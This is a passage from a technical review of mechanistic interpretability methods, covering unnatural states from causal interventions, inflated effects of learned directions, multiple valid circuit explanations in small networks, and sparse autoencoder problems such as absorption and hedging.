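*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that unnatural states are hard to avoid. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius *r* centred on zero. Combining the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the disc, 1.41*r* from its centre. Swapping coordinates can produce unnatural states for any shape except a box aligned with the axes. The paper also tested three methods on real models and found that all of them shifted activations away from their natural distribution: adding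 the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS.

The paper calls a divergence harmless if it does not affect later computations. The state (1, 0, 5) differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only in the disconnected unit, so this divergence is harmless. Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim researchers want to support. The state (3, 2, 1) differs from (5, 0, 5) by (−2, 2, −4), which also leaves the output unchanged because 2 × 2 − 4 = 0. This divergence is harmless for the claim that the layer's output now corresponds to *x* = 5, but it undermines a claim about which unit carries *x*.

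A pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in situations that the researchers didn't test. The paper's example is a network that takes four activations, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and computes three units:

*u*₁ = ReLU(0.75*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.5*d* − 0.5)
*u*₂ = ReLU(*b* − 0.5)
*u*₃ = ReLU(*a* + *b* − *c* − *d*)

The network outputs "class A" if the sum of the units is above zero. The natural states for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit is zero on all four.

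To turn B into A, experimenters might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units are then zero, the third is 0.5, and the network outputs "class A" using a unit that no natural input activates. Nobody trained this direction to produce an effect, so taking a steering vector from ordinary activations does not always prevent this. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention made it output a third class in some contexts where it normally would not. Experimenters who tested only other contexts would have missed this.

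The proposed remedy changes how researchers train the alignment map. Researchers average the network's natural activations on inputs where the algorithm's variables have the values intended by the swap, and penalise patched activations for differing from the average:

penalty = ½ ‖patched − average‖² − ½ cos(patched, average)

The cosine term rewards pointing in the same direction. In Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. The paper also tested a version that applies the penalty only to the subspaces representing the algorithm's variables. This test used a small network that sorted artificial activations into ten classes. Training on this penalty alone gave a distance of 0.007 between patched and natural activations along the two relevant dimensions, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and an IIA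 of 99.9%, compared with 99.7%. Maps trained this way also worked better on a group of classes left out of training, and the amount of divergence during training explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on such classes.

These results are encouraging, but the benefit for new classes has been shown only on simple artificial data, and a smaller divergence doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. Averages can also be misleading targets. In the ReLU example, the average of the two class A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are zero on this average, so the network would not assign it to class A.

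### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

In Makelov and colleagues' MLP experiment, one direction had a much larger effect than the whole layer that contained it. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied such cases systematically across 90 tasks and 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They repeatedly trained DAS to find a single direction, starting from the same initial directions each time and changing only the training objective. They compared each result with whole-state patching, which copies all the activations at the same place. Whole-state patching involves no training, so it transfers only what the network computed there.

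They measured effects as multiples of *T*, the change in the log odds of the two answers when the source input replaces the base input entirely. Whole-state patching at the readout, the output of the last layer at the final token, always has an effect of exactly *T*, because everything that influences the answer has to pass through that point.

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the probability of the source's answer approaches 1. Directions trained this way had effects larger than *T* in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and the median effect ranged from 1.64*T* to 3.00*T* across models. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead penalised the squared difference between the effect and *T*, the median effect was within 3.0% of *T*. The network, data and starting directions were the same, so the objective accounts for the difference.

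The explanation is geometric. Let Δ be the difference between the source's and the base's activations, and let *g* be the gradient, which describes how quickly the output changes as each activation changes. To a first approximation, patching along a direction *d* of length 1 has the effect

(*d* · Δ)(*d* · *g*)

These effects add up to Δ · *g*, the effect of patching the whole state, when summed over a full set of perpendicular directions. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the other directions combined have the opposite effect on the output.

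The formula is exact for Makelov and colleagues' toy network, where Δ is (4, 0, 4) and *g* is (0, 2, 1). Patching along (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) has effects of 4, −4 and 4, which sum to 4. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between Δ and *g*, at about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). Patching along it from *x* = 1 towards *x* = 5 gives an output of 9.3, although no part of the network represents 9.3. A method that maximizes the effect would select this direction over the third unit.

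If all pairs of inputs share one gradient direction, and θ is its angle to the average change in activations, the largest possible effect is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

times that of the whole state. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, which gives a factor of about 3.3. Tanyel and Ayvaz could predict the largest effect from the angle before training, with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6% per model.

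They then mapped six smaller models, patching 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. Cross-entropy directions had significantly larger effects than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, the learned direction changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, whether the region was patched alone or together with another. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04*T*, but a map of learned effects would still mark many places that the network doesn't seem to use for the task.

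Much of the excess came from changes in attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns at their values from the base run, the total excess fell by 58%, while the total effect of whole-state patching fell by 10%. A learned direction can make a later token attend to a position it otherwise would not.

These findings cast doubt on rankings that favour methods with larger effects. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, DAS scored about two to three times as high as whole-state patching, and Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute the gap to the excess. A large effect may still come from a good direction, since the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than whole-state patching (140.7% compared with 123.6%).

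### Which checks help

Comparing a learned direction with whole-state patching at the same place takes little compute and no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend attributing any effect beyond that of whole-state patching to the direction that training chose, and not treating a learned effect as evidence that the network uses a place where whole-state patching has no effect. This comparison would have exposed the MLP direction in GPT-2 Small, but not (1, 1, 0) in the toy network, which has exactly the same effect as the whole state. A direction trained to match the whole-state effect would also pass, even if it were the wrong direction. The comparison can also be too strict, because whole-state patching misses signals that cancel and, if applied in one place, effects that need several positions to change together. Whole-state patching is also a poor reference when the inputs differ in several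 properties and the experiment should change only one, because it copies them all.

Removing the disconnected part of a direction tests more specifically for a dormant pathway. This works best on the neurons of an MLP layer, because the output weights determine which dimensions affect the layer's output. In the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues found no dimension without an effect on later components, so they had to define "disconnected" relative to the three name mover heads. The result is only as reliable as the earlier finding that those heads are responsible for the behavior.

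Researchers can also measure how far patched activations lie from natural ones. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for studying reward models, which score language models' answers during training. The library measures this distance relative to the natural spread of activations in each direction. It labels a distant patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. This rule is too crude, because a faithful patch can be both unnatural and effective, as (1, 0, 5) is, and a patch with no effect in the tested contexts may change behaviour in others.

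Holding attention fixed during an intervention detects effects that depend on redirected attention. It misses other effects that the network does not produce on its own, including all of those that arise at the readout, because no attention layers come after the readout.

Testing on new examples exposes many artificial non-linear maps, but it does little to reveal directions that overstate what the network does. On new sentence templates for the indirect object task with two names, cross-entropy directions still exceeded *T* in all 13 cases that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested. Old and new inputs share the geometry that creates the excess, so a direction can generalise well and still have this problem.

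Researchers can also choose directions without optimizing for their effect on the output. Outside the indirect object task, differences between average activations had effects close to those of whole-state patching. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) finds whole subspaces from the arrangement of the activations alone, then uses patching only to test them. Choosing directions this way avoids favoring those with exaggerated effects, but the ReLU example shows that even a difference between averages can activate a hidden pathway.

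The most direct check is to trace which components write to a direction on ordinary inputs and which read from it, as Makelov and colleagues did for the residual stream. This tests the direction's functional role itself, but it takes much more work and requires already knowing much about the circuit.

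## Exhaustive searches in small networks

In a network with fewer than a dozen neurons, researchers can list every candidate explanation of a given kind and test them all. They can then check directly whether exactly one explanation meets their criteria, which nobody can do for a language model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ran such searches on networks that compute logic gates and nearly always found many explanations that met the criteria.

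### Two strategies applied to XOR

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. An explanation has to specify which simpler gates the network combines, such as AND and OR, and which neurons compute them.

Méloux and colleagues divide existing methods into two strategies. Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret its parts, as Wang and colleagues did for the indirect object task. Others choose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network, as in distributed alignment search.

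For the circuit-first strategy, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork with everything else removed, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to assign a logic gate to each neuron. They chose a cut-off, counted activations above it as 1 and those below as 0, and accepted any gate that produced those values from the values already assigned to the neurons feeding it. The search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

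The algorithm-first strategy starts with a formula for XOR and tries to match its intermediate gates to every possible set of neurons. It keeps the mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, leaving out any that a broader mapping already includes. Only two formulas were tested on this network. Both fitted perfectly, and together they had 159 mappings.

### One set of activations, two readings

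A second XOR network of the same shape shows how such explanations can conflict. One of its circuits has 24 interpretations. It uses two neurons in the second hidden layer, here called P and Q, and the cut-offs that Méloux and colleagues list imply that each neuron has three levels of activation:

| Inputs | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | below 0.151 | above 0.987 |
| 0 and 0 | between 0.151 and 0.397 | between 0.777 and 0.987 |
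| 1 and 1 | above 0.397 | below 0.777 |

A gate has only two values, so the interpreter has to put one cut-off somewhere among three levels. Two of the resulting interpretations are:

| | P decides the answer | Q decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of P | the inputs match (cut-off 0.151) | both inputs are 1 (cut-off 0.397) |
| Meaning of Q | the inputs are not both 1 (cut-off 0.777) | exactly one input is 1 (cut-off 0.987) |
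| Output neuron | reverses P and ignores Q | copies Q and ignores P |

Both readings give the right answer on all four inputs, but they disagree about which neuron the output depends on. An experimenter could test this by running the circuit on (0, 1) and replacing P's activation with its value from (1, 1). The output should change from 1 to 0 if it depends only on P, and stay the same if it depends only on Q. The circuit-first criterion only checks that the gates fit the activations, so it accepts both readings. The output neuron might also use both P and Q, in which case neither reading is right.

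Other interpretations on the list barely differ. With the cut-off at 0.777, Q can be read as the OR of the two neurons feeding into it, or as a copy of one of them. These gates differ only in a case that never occurs, because it would require the inputs to be both 0 and both 1 at once. The totals therefore overstate how much the explanations differ, and part of the ambiguity comes from allowing only two-valued variables.

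The algorithm-first search uses swaps, and it was much more selective on this network. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR, and only four passed, with twelve mappings in total. Two of the four are

not (*A* and *B*), and (*A* or *B*)

not [(*A* and *B*), or not (*A* or *B*)]

These two formulas are the same except that some of the 0 and 1 labels are reversed, and they map to the same neurons. The other two formulas also differ from each other only in this way, and they add a redundant check that at least one input is 1. In all four formulas, the first hidden layer computes "both" and "at least one". The formulas don't determine which neuron does what, because either of two neurons can represent "at least one". In this network, swaps narrowed down the algorithm much more than its location.

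### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks, varying the number of neurons in each hidden layer from two to five.

| Strategy | Median explanations, two neurons per layer | Median explanations, five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

The circuit-first counts are too low because the search skipped the densest circuits to save time. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training networks to a lower error only modestly reduced the number of matching algorithms. Untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations.

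Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute up to six logic gates at once, expecting these networks to have less spare capacity for each gate. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, but did not change significantly beyond four.

They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. It had two hidden layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three neurons. They searched only the small final part and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced its behaviour. Combining any of these with the intact earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many. A larger network can therefore still have many circuits, but the part they searched had only one more input than the XOR network in their main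 example.

### Three accounts of a multiplier

Testing every input can establish what a component does without revealing how it does it. The best-known case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With 59 numbers instead of 12, 40 + 30 gives 11. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) studied a one-layer transformer trained on this task. The network represents each number *a* as an angle, using cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*) for a few frequencies *w*. Adding two angles requires multiplication:

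cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The paper found directions in the MLP's activations along which cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) accounted for over 90% of the variance. The output weights use these directions. The MLP's role was therefore to multiply. The paper checked this by trying all the inputs, but did not explain how a layer of ReLUs could multiply.

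Lawrence Chan later hypothesised that the layer used a difference of two squares:

*xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4

For 3 and 5, this gives 16 − 1 = 15. ReLU neurons can approximate each square with a series of straight segments.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, proposed a third account, in which the layer approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

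Here *k* is a frequency, *c* is a possible answer, and φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the integral, which is the area under a curve. The formula requires each neuron's output phase to be twice its input phase, and the trained neurons matched this almost exactly. Yip and colleagues also used the formula to calculate an upper limit on the layer's error from the weights, without running every input. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the outputs, because it explains why the weights produce those outputs.

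But the third account comes from a different version of the network, in which attention is constant. Its MLP receives the average of the two numbers' cosines and sines, and doubles the angle from *k*(*a* + *b*)/2 to *k*(*a* + *b*). Doubling an angle also involves multiplication, since cos(2*s*) = cos²(*s*) − sin²(*s*), but Yip and colleagues' results are direct evidence only about the constant-attention version.

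All three accounts are consistent with the layer acting as a multiplier on ordinary inputs, but they may differ on other inputs. If an experimenter doubled everything entering the layer, exact multiplication would quadruple the output. The layer that Yip and colleagues describe has no added constants, so its output would only double. "Multiplier" therefore describes what the layer does within the range the network normally uses, and several mechanisms could produce that behavior.

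### Simplicity and scale

One reply to these results is that explanations don't have to be unique if they let us predict and control behaviour well enough. Researchers who want a single explanation often suggest choosing the simplest. Méloux and colleagues object that one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. In their experiments, selecting for sparsity also did not identify a unique explanation.

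*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that choosing the simplest circuit can fail to give a unique answer, even in a tiny network. The network is an OR gate whose two units, A and B, both copy the input, so a circuit containing only A or only B reproduces its behaviour. The two circuits are the same size, and swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats A and B alike can choose between the circuits. Further interventions can rule out both. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit containing only B still predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A. Only the larger circuit, with both units, predicts every result.

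"Simplest" can also have several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a six-component network to distinguish four definitions of a minimal circuit. The network combines its components' outputs with XOR, so two identical contributions cancel. Removing either component changes the output, but removing both does not. A search that removes one component at a time would keep both and miss the smaller circuit.

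Large networks might have fewer valid explanations because they have to perform many tasks with the same components. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to demonstrate it. So far, the problem has persisted. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for subnetworks that solve the indirect object task with all other connections set to zero. They penalised each search for reusing connections that earlier searches had found. Two of the subnetworks, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, chose the right name every time but had only 96 connections in common. Across 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every result. However, a search that can choose among more than 32,000 connections might assemble a solution that the intact model doesn't use, just as a trained steering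 edit can create an effect.

The circuits were also more alike when they had to reproduce more of the model's behaviour. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues trained some circuits only to choose the right name and others to match GPT-2's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6.4% in the first case and 34% in the second. Chen and colleagues think the stricter objective makes circuits keep connections that have little to do with the task. But the result also fits the experiments with several gates, where networks that had to compute more gates had fewer explanations.

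Exhaustive search is possible in a language model if researchers first narrow it to a few neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. One question, for example, leads from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. For each question, the study chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets. Copying the neurons' activations from a question about the first step usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, which is "France" in this example. The full group of neurons had this effect in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common each had it too. But the neurons' effects were roughly additive, so any subset with a large enough total effect would work. This is a much milder form of non-uniqueness than having two competing algorithms.

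### When two interpretations count as the same

Counting explanations requires a rule for when two are the same. Circuits with different connections may still do the same thing, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task, in which a model sees A B C D and later A B C, and must predict D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using rare tokens for some and common tokens for others. The circuits looked different, but connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared across most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that used separate components for two different rules.

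Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method of analysis and reached a less reassuring result. The study applied 7,561 combinations of settings from published work to GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections, and functional agreement was barely above chance. The most common conclusion placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers. However, a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and different fragments of one mechanism may behave differently in isolation. The disagreement therefore does not establish that GPT-2 has several mechanisms for the task.

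*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The two XOR formulas with reversed labels then count as one interpretation. The readings in which P or Q decides the answer remain different, because a network could use only P.

Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so the paper estimates equivalence from a sample. To compare two models, researchers make a variant of each by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. They then measure how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's. The score is near 0 if each model is consistently closer to its own variant than to the other model, and 1 if this is true only half the time.

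The paper tested this score on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted its elements. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms. On the indirect object task, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models.

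Whether two networks have the same interpretation still depends on the level of detail. Researchers call the algorithm in the original modular addition network the "clock" and the one in the constant-attention version the "pizza". The pizza's scores for possible answers are proportional to |cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, while the clock's do not depend on *a* − *b*. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) nevertheless describes both as the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders.

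The equivalence score also requires a known circuit, because researchers have to know which parts they can alter safely. If several circuits fit, the choice among them could affect the score. The method compares whole networks without describing their algorithms, so it could show that two XOR networks work alike without showing whether P or Q decides the answer in either.

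## Evidence from sparse autoencoders

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a network's activations, without labels, and get a long list of candidate features to interpret afterwards. Unlike most of the methods so far, this doesn't require an initial hypothesis, such as a property for a probe to predict or an algorithm to match.

### From activations to latents and back

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a list of activations *x* into a longer list of latent activations *f*, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction and adds up the results to reconstruct *x*:

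*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

reconstruction = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

Training adjusts the weights *W* and constants *b* to minimise

‖*x* − reconstruction‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, on the latents' total activation, which pushes most latents to zero.

Suppose a layer has two activations and the SAE has three latents, A, B and C. Each latent uses one corner of the triangle from the superposition example as both its encoder weights and its decoder direction: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. The constants are zero and λ is 0.2. For *x* = (2, 0.1), the encoder's weighted sums are 2, −0.91 and −1.09, so only A is active after the ReLU. The first row below shows this result, and the other two show alternatives that a different encoder could produce.

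| Activations of A, B, C | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 2.058, 0.115, 0 | (2, 0.1) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 1.9, 0, 0 | (1.9, 0) | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

A perfect reconstruction needs a second latent, which adds more to the penalty than it removes in error. The option with the lowest total loss therefore understates A's activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes newer designs that avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU SAE sets a latent to zero only if it falls below a learned threshold, and penalises the number of active latents instead of their size.

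The standard SAE objective has no term for causal or functional role. In the three-unit network with the dormant pathway, whose natural states are (*x*, 0, *x*), reconstructing the disconnected first unit would reduce the loss as much as reconstructing the third, which produces the output. An SAE could also omit a small component that strongly affects later layers, with little increase in loss. Researchers therefore need separate tests to find out what a latent does.

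### Giving a latent a meaning

Researchers usually start by looking for what the texts that most activate a latent have in common. A language model can describe the pattern, and researchers can check the description by having a model use it alone to predict the latent's activations on new text. To estimate the latent's effect, they use the logit lens, which multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the network's output weights to find the tokens it would promote if no later layer changed its contribution. They can also ablate the latent, or steer the network by raising the latent's activation, and observe the output.

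Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied all of these checks to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs of several sizes on 8 billion activation samples and mainly studied one with 4,096 latents. Because training had not used the latents' effects on the transformer's output, the researchers could treat those effects as independent evidence.

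One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those where its activation was above 5. It missed some Arabic text, including several instances of the prefix "al-", where a second latent was active instead. Ablating the first latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Holding latents at high values made the model produce text that matched their interpretations. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so examining neurons one at a time would have missed this feature.

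Bricken and colleagues had picked the Arabic latent because it was easy to test, so they also examined a broader sample. One of them rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the full range of activation strengths. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. In an automated test, a language model used each unit's description to judge which tokens the unit would promote. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, with 50% expected by chance. Replacing the MLP layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides.

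These checks covered both the causes and the effects of latents, so they are much better evidence than a list of top-activating texts. But a latent in the MLP of a one-layer model affects the output almost directly, while in a deeper model many layers can transform its contribution first.

### Input roles and output roles

The encoder determines when a latent is active, and the decoder determines what it adds to the reconstruction. A description based on activating texts covers only the first of these. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both sides in the language models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each latent, they used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens it should promote most. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they strongly activated the latent while the model continued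 the neutral prompt "In my experience," and took the listed token that then ranked highest:

output score ≈ (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

They subtract the same quantity for the unaltered model, which is close to zero on a neutral prompt.

| Latent | Input score | Output score | Result of strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| "primary" (layer 8) | 0.822 | 0.000005 | repeats "school" |
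| "hair" (layer 22) | 0 | 0.808 | repeats "hair" |

At a moderate strength, the "hair" latent produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. No strength worked for the "primary" latent. Raising it made the model continue as if the previous word had been "primary", so the latent's causal role was to pass information about the input to later layers. The output score misses this role because it counts only the tokens the logit lens lists. A low score is therefore a reason not to steer with a latent, but the network may still use it.

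In a random sample of 100 latents per layer, high input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones. Middle layers scored low on both, and few latents scored high on both. Selecting latents by output score clearly improved steering. Without selection, the steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 intended tokens. Dropping latents with output scores below 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents and raised the average by about 0.4, and a cut-off of 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Random subsets of the same size did not significantly improve steering. Part of the improvement nearly follows from how the output score is defined, since the score and the steering measure both rise when the model outputs the same listed tokens, but the steering test used 50 other prompts and longer continuations.

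### Splitting, absorption and hedging

An SAE can also divide up the activations differently from the network. The most benign case is splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues' 512-latent SAE had one latent for base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits, while their 4,096-latent SAE had three. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 containing ordinary text.

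Feature splitting can reveal real distinctions. For instance, the latent for digits lowered the predicted probability of another digit coming next. This prediction is correct because the tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into one token.

Absorption is more misleading, because a latent that seems to have a clear meaning is inactive on some inputs that fit it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a latent in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was inactive on "short", although a linear probe could detect the first letter from the model's activations and the model could name it. Instead, a latent for the word "short" was active. This latent's direction overlapped with the probe's direction only about a fifth as much as the main latent's did, but it activated about five times as strongly as the main latent does when active,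 so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it changed the model's answer far more than ablating any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from this latent, ablating it had no significant effect.

The sparsity penalty explains this. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "short" has the direction (0, 1), so the word "short" produces the activations (1, 1) in the network. Two latents with those directions would each activate at 1, giving a penalty of 2λ. A single latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) and an activation of 1.41 gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of only 1.41λ. The encoder can switch off the first latent on "short" by subtracting the network's second activation from its first. In this example, the network represents both properties separately, and the first latent's failure to activate on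 "short" comes entirely from the SAE.

Ablating the "starts with S" latent on "short" would change nothing, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use first letters there. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published. It was more common in SAEs that were wider (had more latents) or sparser. Recent work on hierarchical dictionaries, such as *Tree SAE* (2026), still uses their first-letter test to measure absorption.

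Narrow SAEs have a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. An SAE with too few latents for two correlated features can mix part of one into the latent for the other. Chanin et al. trained an SAE with a single latent on two artificial features at right angles, where the second occurred only with the first, in a fifth of cases. The latent should have learned only the first feature, but it also picked up a component of the second, about a quarter as large, because reconstructing both imperfectly gave a smaller average squared error. If the second feature usually occurred without the first, the latent picked up a negative component instead.

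They looked for hedging in Gemma 2 2B by adding one latent to a trained SAE with 8,192 latents and continuing to train it. The new latent responded to CSS, the code that sets a web page's appearance. The existing latent that lost the largest component in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to CSS files. The old latent had apparently included some of the CSS feature.

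Making the dictionary wider reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent absorption by training the first few latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. But the innermost groups are in effect narrow SAEs, so they hedge more. Giving the inner groups less weight in training improved several measures but did not eliminate either problem.

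### Why a larger dictionary does not settle the matter

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with unlimited latents would find an ideal set of features, and that smaller SAEs give a coarse summary of that set. Leask and colleagues tested whether larger SAEs approach such a canonical set, which they require to be unique, complete and atomic (none of its features breaks down into others).

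"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compared SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a moved latent reduces the reconstruction error, it carries information the smaller SAE was missing. If the error rises, the latent duplicates existing ones and should replace them. Many latents were new, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the 768-latent SAE had no close match and reconstructed activations much worse where that latent was active.

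Some latents in the larger dictionaries combined simpler features, so they were not atomic. As with the red cubes and blue eggs, a colour and a shape can count as two features or as one combined feature. The sparsity penalty favours the combined feature even if the network handles colour and shape separately. With three colours and three shapes, a blue square activates two latents in a dictionary of six (one for each colour and each shape) but only one in a dictionary of nine (one for each combination).

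To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent SAE. The second SAE described each latent using about four of its own 2,304 "meta-latents". The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on the network.

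The decomposition accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so "Einstein" may include something these parts leave out. A later layer that retrieves facts about Einstein might well use the combination as a unit. Leask and colleagues' tests cannot rule this out, because they measure only reconstruction and the geometry of directions, but they do make it unlikely that a larger dictionary will reveal the right units. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

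### Comparisons with simpler methods

If SAEs find the features a network uses, their latents should be good at detecting concepts and changing the network's behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 concepts per layer, using two layers from each of two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from automated labels for the SAE latents themselves.

The detection score is how often a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so chance is 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

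| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through small additions to the weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without the model's activations | 0.914 | not tested |

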